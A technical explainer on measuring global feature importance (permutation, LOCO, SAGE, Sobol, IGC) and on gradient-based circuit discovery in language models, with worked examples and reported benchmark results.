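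Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the procedure on 12 datasets with several kinds of local explanation, including ones based on SmoothGrad. On many datasets, five formulas predicted the original model's outputs for new examples about as well as the full set of 500. In a particle physics dataset, four formulas matched what physicists know about the two types of particle the model had to distinguish.

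The list can only be as good as the explanations it comes from. On a dataset of incomes, a single linear formula for all the data predicted the model's outputs for new people better than the full set of local explanations did, though it was accurate enough for only about 60 per cent of the people. Part of the difficulty is choosing which local formula to use for a new person. The procedure uses the one that fits the most similar training example, but two people can be similar in most respects and still fall on opposite sides of a switch in the model's behaviour. The procedure can't use IG attributions directly, because they divide the output for one input among its features and don't predict the output for another input.

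## Measuring global importance directly

An analyst can define a feature's importance over the whole dataset directly, rather than build a global ranking from attributions for single predictions. The usual measure is how much removing the feature raises the model's error, so the result depends on how the analyst removes it.

### Permuting, retraining and SAGE

Permutation importance takes a feature away by shuffling its column, so that each row gets the value from a random row. The analyst does this on held-out data and measures the rise in average loss:

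PIᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ [ℓ(yⱼ, F(x̃⁽ʲ⁾)) − ℓ(yⱼ, F(x⁽ʲ⁾))]

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error, yⱼ is the true outcome, and x̃⁽ʲ⁾ is row j with the shuffled value of feature i. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) credits the method to Breiman (2001). The method measures how much the trained model's accuracy depends on the feature's correct value. Each shuffle requires one run of the model over the data and no retraining.

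Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) removes the column before training:

LOCOᵢ = E[ℓ(Y, F₋ᵢ(X₋ᵢ))] − E[ℓ(Y, F(X))]

X₋ᵢ is every feature except i, and F₋ᵢ is a new model trained on those features. LOCO measures what the feature adds once all the others are available. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, consider this the right measure for deciding whether to collect another variable. LOCO requires one extra training run per feature. To limit the computation, they tune each model once on all the features and reuse the settings, although these may not suit the smaller feature set. Tabular foundation models avoid the retraining because they read labelled rows as context and don't update their weights, so the analyst only has to delete the feature's column from the context and test rows.

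SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley value to the model's predictive performance:

SAGEᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The value v(S) is the reduction in loss, compared with always predicting the average output, when the model is given only the features in S. The scores add up to the reduction with all the features, so SAGE divides the model's performance among them. As Covert and colleagues point out, the scores stay the same if gene counts are replaced with their logarithms and the model is adjusted to match. The same replacement could change a ranking by raw gradients.

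Twenty features form more than a million sets, so software samples them. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) adds features in random orders and fills in those not yet added with values from sampled rows. More rows give steadier scores but take more time and memory. Covert and colleagues suggest sampling until the largest standard error falls below a small share, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They also prove that SAGE values are averages of SHAP values computed on the loss instead of the output, but calculating them that way took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs.

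### Variance and squared gradients

Some global measures use only the model and its inputs. Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output, assuming that the features are independent. The first-order index covers what a feature explains alone, and the total index includes all its interactions:

First-order: Sᵢ = Var(E[F | Xᵢ]) / Var(F)

Total: Tᵢ = E[Var(F | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(F)

A feature's total index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, with every other feature fixed. An analyst can estimate it by shuffling that feature's column, averaging the squared changes in the output, and dividing by 2Var(F).

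The mean squared gradient, (1/n) Σⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ)², measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a feature at typical data points. It requires one backward pass per example.

We can compare these measures on the earlier model F = x₁ + 3x₂x₃ + 20x₄, assuming it predicts the outcome perfectly. Its output has a variance of 12.96, of which 9 comes from the product 3x₂x₃ and 3.96 from x₄.

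| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0 | 18 | 18 | 7.92 |
| LOCO, if the new models are the best possible | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3.96 |
| SAGE, squared error | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.96 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Total Sobol index | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Mean squared gradient | 1 | 9 | 9 | 400 |

Permutation importance is twice LOCO here because predicting from a shuffled value adds more error than predicting the average. Without x₂, a retrained model predicts 0 for the product and has a squared error of 9. With x₂ shuffled, the original model is right half the time and off by 6 the other half, so its mean squared error is 18. Dividing the permutation scores by 2 × 12.96 gives the total Sobol indices, so permutation importance and the total Sobol index differ only in scale when the predictions are perfect and the features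 are independent.

SAGE narrows the gap between x₂ and x₄ because it splits the 9 units from the product of x₂ and x₃ between those two features. The total indices count the product in full for both features, so they sum to 1.69. The first-order indices leave it out because you can't predict the product's sign from x₂ alone. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes a version of SAGE that divides the variance of the model's output. For this model, it gives the same scores as the SAGE row because the output equals the outcome.

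The mean squared gradient ranks x₄ first because its slope is 20, even though x₄ is nearly always 0. It also gives x₁ a score of 1, although x₁ never varies. Multiplying each score by the feature's variance gives 0, 9, 9 and 3.96, the same as LOCO. The match is exact because the output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. For F = x² with a standard normal x, the product is 4 but the variance of the output is 2.

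Ranking features by squared gradients can also fail when the output saturates. Suppose the output is 0 for x below 0, equals x between 0 and 1, and is 1 for x above 1. If half the data lie at −1 and half at 2, every gradient is 0, though x completely determines the output. Permuting x would raise the squared error of a perfect model by 0.5.

The average gradient outer product extends the mean squared gradient to pairs of features. It is the matrix

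M = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇F(x⁽ʲ⁾) ∇F(x⁽ʲ⁾)ᵀ,

whose diagonal holds the mean squared gradients, while the other entries are average products of two slopes. The matrix shows which combinations of features the model responds to. For F = (x₁ + x₂)² with independent standard normal features, all four entries are 8. The response in the direction (1, −1) is therefore 0, which is correct because raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

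The off-diagonal entries don't measure interactions. In the four-feature model, x₂ and x₃ interact, but their entry is the average of 9x₂x₃, which is 0. The entry for x₁ and x₄ is 20, although those features don't interact.

### Integrated Gradient Correlation

Integrated Gradient Correlation (IGC), introduced in 2024, still computes attributions for single examples but weights them by the true outcomes before averaging. The weighting makes the scores sum to the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes.

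The derivation starts from completeness. With baselines drawn from the data, feature i's attributions aⱼᵢ satisfy Σᵢ aⱼᵢ = F(x⁽ʲ⁾) − F̄, where F̄ is the average output. The correlation is

r = (1/n) Σⱼ (F(x⁽ʲ⁾) − F̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / (σ_F σ_Y),

where ȳ is the average outcome and σ_F and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the predictions and outcomes. Replacing F(x⁽ʲ⁾) − F̄ with the sum of the attributions splits r into one term per feature:

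IGCᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼᵢ (yⱼ − ȳ) / (σ_F σ_Y)

A negative attribution raises a feature's score if the outcome is below average, so useful effects in opposite directions don't cancel as they do in a signed mean. In the four-feature model, x₂ gets an attribution of 1.5 when the product is 3 and −1.5 when it is −3. Both cases contribute 4.5 to the average, and dividing by 12.96 gives 0.35. The four scores are 0, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31, which before rounding sum to the perfect correlation of 1. In this example they equal SAGE's shares of the total, but the two measures will generally differ when IG and the Shapley value divide an interaction differently.

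The total is the same with any fixed baseline, because F(x′) is a constant and the deviations yⱼ − ȳ average to zero. The baseline can still change each feature's share of the total.

IGC's developers tested it on brain scans from people looking at photographs. They trained a network with five convolutional layers to predict the activity at each point of the brain from the image, then examined four points in the primary visual cortex. The correlations between predicted and measured activity were 0.34, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.63. Each IGC map divided one of these correlations among the pixels, so the scores in any area of the image add up to that area's share. The maps broadly, but not completely, matched the areas that a conventional method had assigned to the same points. The conventional method relies on its own approximations, so the differences don't show which method is more accurate.

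They also tested a handwritten-digit network that was more than 99 per cent accurate. Ordinary IG maps of different 4s gave strong positive attributions to the gap between the top branches, but in slightly different places. The IGC maps, computed separately for each digit class, mostly followed the average outlines of the digits. Some high scores lay outside the strokes, such as in the centre of a 0, where ink would suggest another digit.

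Changing the network's architecture changed these maps only slightly. Replacing IG with Shapley values barely changed them, though this was tested on just 1,000 images because of the computation involved. These results suggest that the scores are stable for centred digits, where a pixel's position has a fairly consistent meaning, but they don't show whether the high-scoring pixels are the ones the network depends on.

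The rough amount of work for these measures, with 10,000 rows and 20 features, is as follows:

| Measure | Uses true outcomes | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, 10 shuffles per feature | Yes | 2 million model runs |
| LOCO | Yes | 20 new training runs |
| SAGE, 10,000 random orders and 512 sampled rows per step | Yes | 100 million model runs |
| Total Sobol indices, one shuffle per feature | No | 210,000 model runs |
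| Mean squared gradients | No | 10,000 gradients |
| IGC, 200 gradients per row | Yes | 2 million gradients |

### Useful features and overfitted ones

Attributions of a model's output can't show whether a feature is useful or the model has overfitted to it, because their formulas contain only the model and its inputs. Changing the true outcomes without changing the model leaves every attribution the same.

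Suppose F = a + b, where a and b are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In one case the true outcome is a + b. In the other it is a plus noise with a variance of 1, and the model learned to use b only because b happened to match the noise in a small training set. On new data, the scores for b are:

| Score for b | Outcome is a + b | Outcome is a + noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute IG, zero baseline | 1 | 1 |
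| Total Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO, if the new model predicts a | 1 | −1 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 |
| IGC | 0.5 | 0 |

Permuting b doesn't change the error in the second case because b is already unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance therefore shows that b is useless but not that it is harmful. LOCO and SAGE do show the harm, because removing b from the model lowers the squared error from 2 to 1. Like permutation importance, IGC gives b a score of 0, even though removing b would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.71.

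In the earlier simulation from *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, permutation importance on test data identified all 20 random features as irrelevant, including those with SHAP scores above zero. Using test data is essential because shuffling an overfitted feature in the training data would destroy the chance match that the model had learned, which would raise the error and make the feature look useful.

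A model can rely on a feature that scores low on held-out data. In the second case, b moves every prediction up or down by 1, which matters to a person whose loan depends on the prediction. *General Pitfalls* therefore recommends auditing what a model relies on with a measure based on predictions, such as mean absolute SHAP values, even if the feature doesn't improve accuracy.

### Correlated features

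Permuting one of several correlated features creates unrealistic inputs, such as a tall adult with the weight of a toddler, and the model's behaviour on them can dominate the score.

Suppose two columns, a and b, are always equal, and both are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The models F = a and G = a + 10(a − b) make identical predictions for every real row. If the outcome is a, permuting b has no effect on F but raises the mean squared error of G by 200, because half the rows now have a − b equal to 2 or −2. LOCO avoids these impossible rows but, like the remove-and-retrain test, it evaluates a retrained model. Both columns score 0 because either can replace the other, so LOCO can't show that F depends entirely on a.

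Conditional permutation is a compromise that shuffles a feature only in ways consistent with the other features. *General Pitfalls* compared importance methods on a linear model that used two related features, X₂ and X₃. Both were relevant under ordinary permutation importance, but only X₃ was relevant under the conditional version, because X₂ added no information of its own. SAGE, when missing features were filled in conditionally, gave importance to every feature in the data, including those the model didn't use.

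Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which several of these definitions disagree. The outcome is ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal features, and a third feature, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z. If Q's correlation with Z is 0.9 and the model predicts ZW, the scores are:

| Measure | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reduction from a model trained on one feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
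| LOCO | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| SAGE, features filled in independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Z has a low LOCO score because Q can mostly replace it. Conditional SAGE credits Q for the same reason, since Q helps predict the outcome when W is known and Z isn't. Filling in the missing features independently of the known ones removes that credit. Covert and colleagues used this method in practice because it takes less work than the conditional version, which requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

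The conditional SAGE scores could mislead an analyst choosing which features to keep, because dropping Q doesn't worsen predictions as long as Z and W remain. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn against using global Shapley scores to select features. They cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the Shapley axioms alone don't make the scores suitable for this.

As in deletion tests, changing related features together avoids many of the impossible rows. *General Pitfalls* describes a study that took this approach, using 1,821 measurements of smartphone behaviour to predict personality. The researchers grouped the measurements into categories such as app use and music listening, then scored each category. In a separate search, they found that app use and overall phone use were usually enough to make the prediction.

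### How the measures compare on real data

Covert and colleagues tested whether a measure's scores predict how well new models perform with only some of the features. They drew several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets, trained a model on each subset, and correlated its performance with the total score of the features in it:

| Measure | Bank marketing | Bike hire | Credit | Breast cancer | Digits |
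|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| LOCO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Models trained on one feature | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

LOCO failed on the breast cancer and digit data, where other genes or pixels can replace almost any single one. SAGE and permutation importance had the same results to two decimal places on every dataset, so this test gives little reason to use SAGE, which takes more computation. In another test on the digits, networks trained on SAGE's top-ranked pixels were the most accurate. Permutation importance gave negative scores to many pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

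Covert and colleagues classify averaged saliency maps and mean absolute SHAP values as unrelated to performance gains, but they left both out of their experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether averaged attributions would rank features less well.

They also used SAGE to find faults in a model's data. When they shifted the month by one in a bank-marketing test set, or recorded call durations in seconds instead of minutes, the model became less accurate and the altered feature's score clearly changed. This monitoring requires true outcomes for the new data, which a bank may not have until long after it makes its predictions.

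When the goal is to learn about the data, the quality of the model can matter more than the choice of measure. A linear model fitted to the outcome ZW learns to predict about 0 for every row, so permuting Z or W has almost no effect, however many test rows there are. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about the data and the loss, that the error in estimated SAGE values consists of a term for how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions and a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows.

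Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested this kind of recovery on simulated data with known importance scores. Tabular foundation models generally matched boosted trees and other established models, and often did better. Their advantage was clearest when importance meant a feature's predictive value on its own. When it meant the value a feature adds to the others, they ranked features better on average, but more often only matched the established models at identifying which features mattered at all.

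## Averaged attributions inside language models

The measures so far rank a model's inputs. The same calculations can rank the parts inside a model, such as its neurons, because the output is also a function of each part's activation. Researchers use these rankings to find a circuit, the subset of parts that carries out a particular task. They score each part, usually by estimating how much the output would change if they replaced its activation. They then average the scores over many prompts and take the highest-scoring parts as the circuit.

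### Replacing one activation

A transformer language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total that later parts take as input, so every part is connected to the ones after it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

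Activation patching measures a part's effect by experiment, using two similar prompts that call for different answers. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The analyst runs the model on the second prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the first prompt with one part's activation replaced by the stored one. If the probability of "are" minus that of "is" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect of the swap is −0.5.

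Each swap takes a separate run of the model, which is too slow for large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test with a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let a be a part's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and m(a) the model's output as a function of that activation. The exact effect of the swap is

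m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a + t(a′ − a)) dt.

This is the formula for Integrated Gradients, except that the path runs from the original activation to its replacement, which reverses the sign. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, since a part's activation can be a vector. If we use only the slope at t = 0, we get the attribution patching estimate:

(a′ − a) · ∇m(a).

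It is gradient × input with the contrasting prompt's activation as the baseline, so it also fails when the output is saturated. Adding integration steps fixes this, as it did for the saturation function f.

Integrating over a single part's change is pointless, because the integral equals the effect that one extra run would measure. Integration saves computation only if many parts move from their old values to their new ones together, so that each step gives a gradient for all of them. But the result then no longer estimates the effect of replacing one part alone. The following table gives the scores for h₁ in three small functions, with activations going from 2 to 0 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the others.

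| Output | Replacing h₁ alone | Single gradient | IG, all parts moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(h₁) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| h₁h₂ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the single gradient matches the experiment and IG doesn't. In the last row, h₁ and h₂ back each other up, so replacing either one alone has no effect. IG still gives both of them a score, which is useful for finding a circuit because the circuit needs at least one of them. Kramár and colleagues mention a related problem in real models: later parts can compensate for a replaced one, so activation patching gives the replaced part less weight.

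### Two ways to miss an important part

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist parts of a model, then test each one by actually replacing its activations. Overestimates do little harm because the tests catch them, but an important part with a low estimate may never reach the shortlist. They found two common causes of such misses and corrected for them in a method called AtP∗.

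One cause of these errors is saturated attention. An attention head uses a softmax to divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens it reads. If it reads two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.9997. If the replacement lowers the first score to −8, that weight falls almost to 0. But the slope at the original score is only 0.00034, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.005. AtP∗ recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the heads takes less compute than two forward passes.

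The other cause is cancellation between a part's direct and indirect effects on the output. Suppose a part raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. AtP∗ blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so cancellation no longer makes the part look unimportant. This requires one backward pass per layer.

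In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the parts with the largest effects using less computation than any alternative except its own variants, and AtP∗ often improved on it. The correction for routes whose effects cancel helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because this cancellation depends on the particular pair. For neurons, they recommend AtP∗ on a single pair and plain attribution patching on a larger set.

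The estimates are less reliable for the reverse experiment, in which the analyst runs the contrasting prompt and restores one original activation. On one task, AtP∗ was notably worse at predicting the effects of this restoration, and Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why. They also warned that gradients may work less well for large components, such as whole layers, than for single neurons or heads.

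### Scoring connections with integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between parts. A later part v reads the sum of the earlier outputs, so if the output of an earlier part u changes from zᵤ to z′ᵤ, the input to v changes by the same amount. The estimated effect of that one connection is therefore

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm,

where ∇ᵥm is the slope of the output with respect to v's input. The same three passes supply every change and every slope, so scoring another connection takes only a multiplication.

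Hanna and colleagues add integrated gradients to this method and call the result EAP-IG. Using the contrasting prompt as the baseline, they mix its token embeddings with those of the original prompt in five proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the slopes. With one step instead of five, the model runs only on the original prompt, and the method reduces to EAP.

EAP-IG only approximates Integrated Gradients for parts inside the network, because an internal activation needn't move in a straight line when the inputs do. Suppose h = x² and the output is h². As x goes from 0 to 1, h and the output both rise by 1. The output's slope with respect to h is 2x², which averages 2/3 over that range of x, so EAP-IG attributes 2/3 to h instead of 1. Interpolating h itself gives the correct 1, but a deep network then needs separate runs for each layer. Hanna and colleagues found that this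 slower version worked about as well as EAP-IG.

They tested the circuits for faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves. The test runs the model on the original prompt but gives every connection outside the circuit its value from the contrasting prompt. If the full model's output is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, a circuit that produces 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

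On six simple language tasks, EAP-IG found circuits in GPT-2 small that were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on a task about comparing years and at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. For matching verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP. The results on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B were similar.

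Real replacements still gave better circuits on one well-known task, in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Their circuits soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the methods used the difference between the two names' logits.

EAP-IG's scores had a higher correlation with the measured effects of replacement than EAP's did (above 0.8 on every task), but EAP's overall ranking of the connections was closer to the measured ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 connections. Most of the 32,491 connections hardly matter, so a rank correlation over all of them mostly reflects the order of unimportant ones.

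Overlap with a known circuit can also be misleading, because a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still lack a connection they need. For the task with Mary and John, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the parts researchers had identified by hand had a faithfulness of 0.

Much of the benefit of EAP-IG may come from using the slopes at both prompts instead of one. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only the slopes at the original and contrasting prompts, without any mixtures, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of the six tasks. They suggest that EAP-IG needs few steps because two matched prompts produce similar activations, unlike a photograph and a black image.

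Integration does work with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. EAP can't use this measure. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its slope at the original prompt is also zero, and EAP gives every connection a score of 0. Integration avoids this problem because it uses the slopes at the mixed prompts, which are nonzero.

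### Sparse features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of neurons can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is its strength on this input, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most strengths are zero on any one input. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to fᵢ is vᵢ · ∇ₓm, so attribution patching works for these features too. If a feature's strength falls from 4 to 0 and this slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is −2.

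Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to Pythia-70M. They treated each ε as another part of the network so that effects missing from the dictionary still received a score. A single gradient was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and other early parts of the network, so they used integrated gradients with 10 steps, interpolating the activations rather than the model's inputs.

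In circuits for matching verbs to subjects, fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's behaviour, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. One circuit small enough to interpret by hand had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

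A practical test gives stronger evidence that the scores identify features the model uses. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy in predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. For the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy, it rose from 24.4 to 76.0. The result depends on the person's judgement as well as on the scores.

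### What each baseline leaves out

The choice of baseline determines which parts can receive a score, as it does for inputs.

| Baseline | Example of its use | Parts that get no score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompt | EAP-IG, and sparse feature circuits for paired prompts | Those with the same activation on both prompts |
| Zero | Sparse feature circuits for single texts, such as the professions data | Features that are inactive |
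| Mean activation | A version of EAP | Those at their average activation |

When a contrasting prompt is used, the scores reflect only what differs between the two prompts. With "keys" and "key", a part that detects that a verb should come next may behave the same way for both and get no score, even though the model's output depends on it. The choice of contrast also determines which task the scores describe. If the analyst replaces a name in the Mary and John sentence with a random one, the scores show how the model picks the right name over a random name, which is only part of completing the sentence.

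Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most inputs. It is harder to justify for an attention head, whose output may never be near zero. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that setting a component to zero can push activations outside their normal range and break the model even when the component is unimportant.

Zero and mean baselines can also be inconsistent between layers. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability and then passes through a ReLU. The mean before the ReLU is 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, but the mean after the ReLU is 0.5. With mean baselines, attributions before the ReLU measure a change from 0, while those after it measure a change from 0.5. A contrasting prompt avoids this problem because all its activations come from the same run of the model.

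### Effects that change sign between prompts

A part can raise the output on some prompts and lower it on others, so the analyst again has to choose between keeping and dropping the signs. Kramár and colleagues measure how much the effects cancel with the cancellation ratio:

1 − |Σⱼ Iⱼ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|,

where Iⱼ is the effect of replacing the part on prompt pair j. Effects of 3, 3 and −2 give 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. An analyst who has already computed the signed mean and the mean absolute effect can get it by dividing the size of the first by the second and subtracting from 1.

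Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio for sentences like the one about Mary and John and reported that cancellation is frequent. They average the absolute values of the estimated effects because cancellation combined with imprecise estimates could hide an important part. For example, if the true effects on two prompts are 1 and −0.8, their mean is 0.1. If the gradient underestimates the first effect by 20 per cent, the estimated mean is 0, and the part disappears from the ranking. The mean absolute effect falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. They didn't test how much this choice improved their results.

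They define a part's true importance, however, as the absolute value of its average effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. The mean absolute effect is never smaller than this, so a shortlist based on it tends to include too many parts rather than too few. That is sensible for a shortlist but not necessarily for a final ranking. For example, a part with effects of 5 and −5 would reach the shortlist and then get a true importance of 0.

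Marks and colleagues keep the signs when they average over prompts, but their output measure makes cancellation less likely. For each pair, it is the log-probability of the verb that fits the contrasting prompt minus that of the verb that fits the original. Suppose a feature represents a plural subject and raises the log-probability of "are" relative to "is" by 1:

| Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Effect on their measure | Effect on "are" minus "is" |
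|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Singular | 1 | −1 |
| Singular | Plural | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the activation removes the feature in the first pair and adds it in the second. Both changes favour the verb that fits the contrasting prompt, so the feature scores 1. With a fixed measure, it would score 0.

When all the prompts follow the same template, Marks and colleagues treat a feature at each token position as a separate part and average its effect over prompts. For ordinary text, they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each prompt before averaging, so opposite effects within a prompt can cancel.

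RMS is another option, especially for finding groups of features that interact strongly across two layers. The analyst attributes each feature in the later layer to the features in the earlier one, then takes the RMS of each attribution over many inputs. The result measures how strong each connection is, but not what it does.

Any average can still hide a part that matters for only a few prompts, such as the parts Kramár and colleagues saw that responded only to a particular name. The scores for a single prompt are therefore more useful for debugging a surprising answer to it.

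Single prompts are less useful for discovering which directions in a layer the model uses repeatedly. For any prompt, an analyst can choose coordinates in which one axis points along the layer's activation vector. With a zero baseline, that axis gets the whole attribution because the other coordinates are all zero. Every prompt would then appear to depend on a single feature of its own. Finding a smaller set of directions that the model reuses requires comparing many prompts.

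### Scores on a common benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding circuits on the same tasks and models. The tasks include the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's parts or connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking and measures their faithfulness.

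Two scores summarise the results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. The scores differ because some parts of a model make its answers worse. Suppose one part adds 3 to the correct answer's lead and another subtracts 1, so the full model's lead is 2. A circuit with only the first part has a faithfulness of 1.5. This raises its CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in the CMD, because the circuit behaves differently from the model.

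In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report scores on test examples hidden from the methods' developers. The first two columns below show their figures averaged over the 11 combinations of model and task. The last column, from a small model trained to contain a known circuit, shows the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it.

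| Method | CPR | CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean activation as baseline | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, mixing the inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixing the activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.59 | – | – |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.89 | – | – |
| Random ranking | – | 0.72 | 0.44 |

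A ranking that recovered nothing until the circuit contained the whole model would score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, because the largest partial circuit contains half the model.

Integrated gradients clearly help find the parts that support the correct answer. With mixed inputs, EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP from the same baseline in all 11 combinations. Its CMD was better (lower) in only four, tied in four and worse in three, so there is little evidence that it reproduces the model's full behaviour better. On the known circuit it did slightly worse than EAP, though that test used only one small model.

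The contrasting prompt had a lower CMD than the mean activation in every combination. This comparison isn't neutral, because the benchmark also uses contrasting prompts to replace everything outside the circuit. On the known circuit, the mean activation did better.

For three combinations, Arad and colleagues also give CPR scores for replacing each connection in turn. These were 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, compared with 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 for EAP-IG with mixed inputs. As the last two combinations show, gradients can produce a better circuit than the experiments they are supposed to approximate. This may be because measuring connections one at a time misses those that can compensate for each other, as in the earlier table.

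Sparse features did less well in another part of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can locate a chosen concept in an activation vector. Mueller and colleagues found them no better at this than the vector's ordinary dimensions. This is consistent with the smaller circuits that Marks and colleagues found, since preserving a behaviour with few parts is a different task from locating a concept chosen in advance.

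Arad and colleagues also describe a method by Nikankin and colleagues that deals directly with changes of sign. It resamples the training prompts, recalculates the EAP-IG scores each time, and removes connections whose scores don't keep a consistent sign. It also controls the proportion of positive connections and chooses the circuit by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding connections one at a time. On the Mary and John task with Llama, it raised the CPR from 2.08 to 2.39. On multiple-choice questions with the same model, it raised the CPR from 1.05 to 1.22 but worsened the CMD from 0.14 to 0.45, though that task has only 50 test questions. Because the method combines three changes, these scores don't show how much the sign filter contributed.

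This filter removes connections with unstable signs, whereas Kramár and colleagues average magnitudes to keep such parts on the shortlist. The filter is useful if the signs change because the estimates are noisy. But if a connection reliably helps on one kind of prompt and hurts on another, the filter may remove something the model depends on. Computing signed means separately for each kind of prompt would distinguish the two cases.
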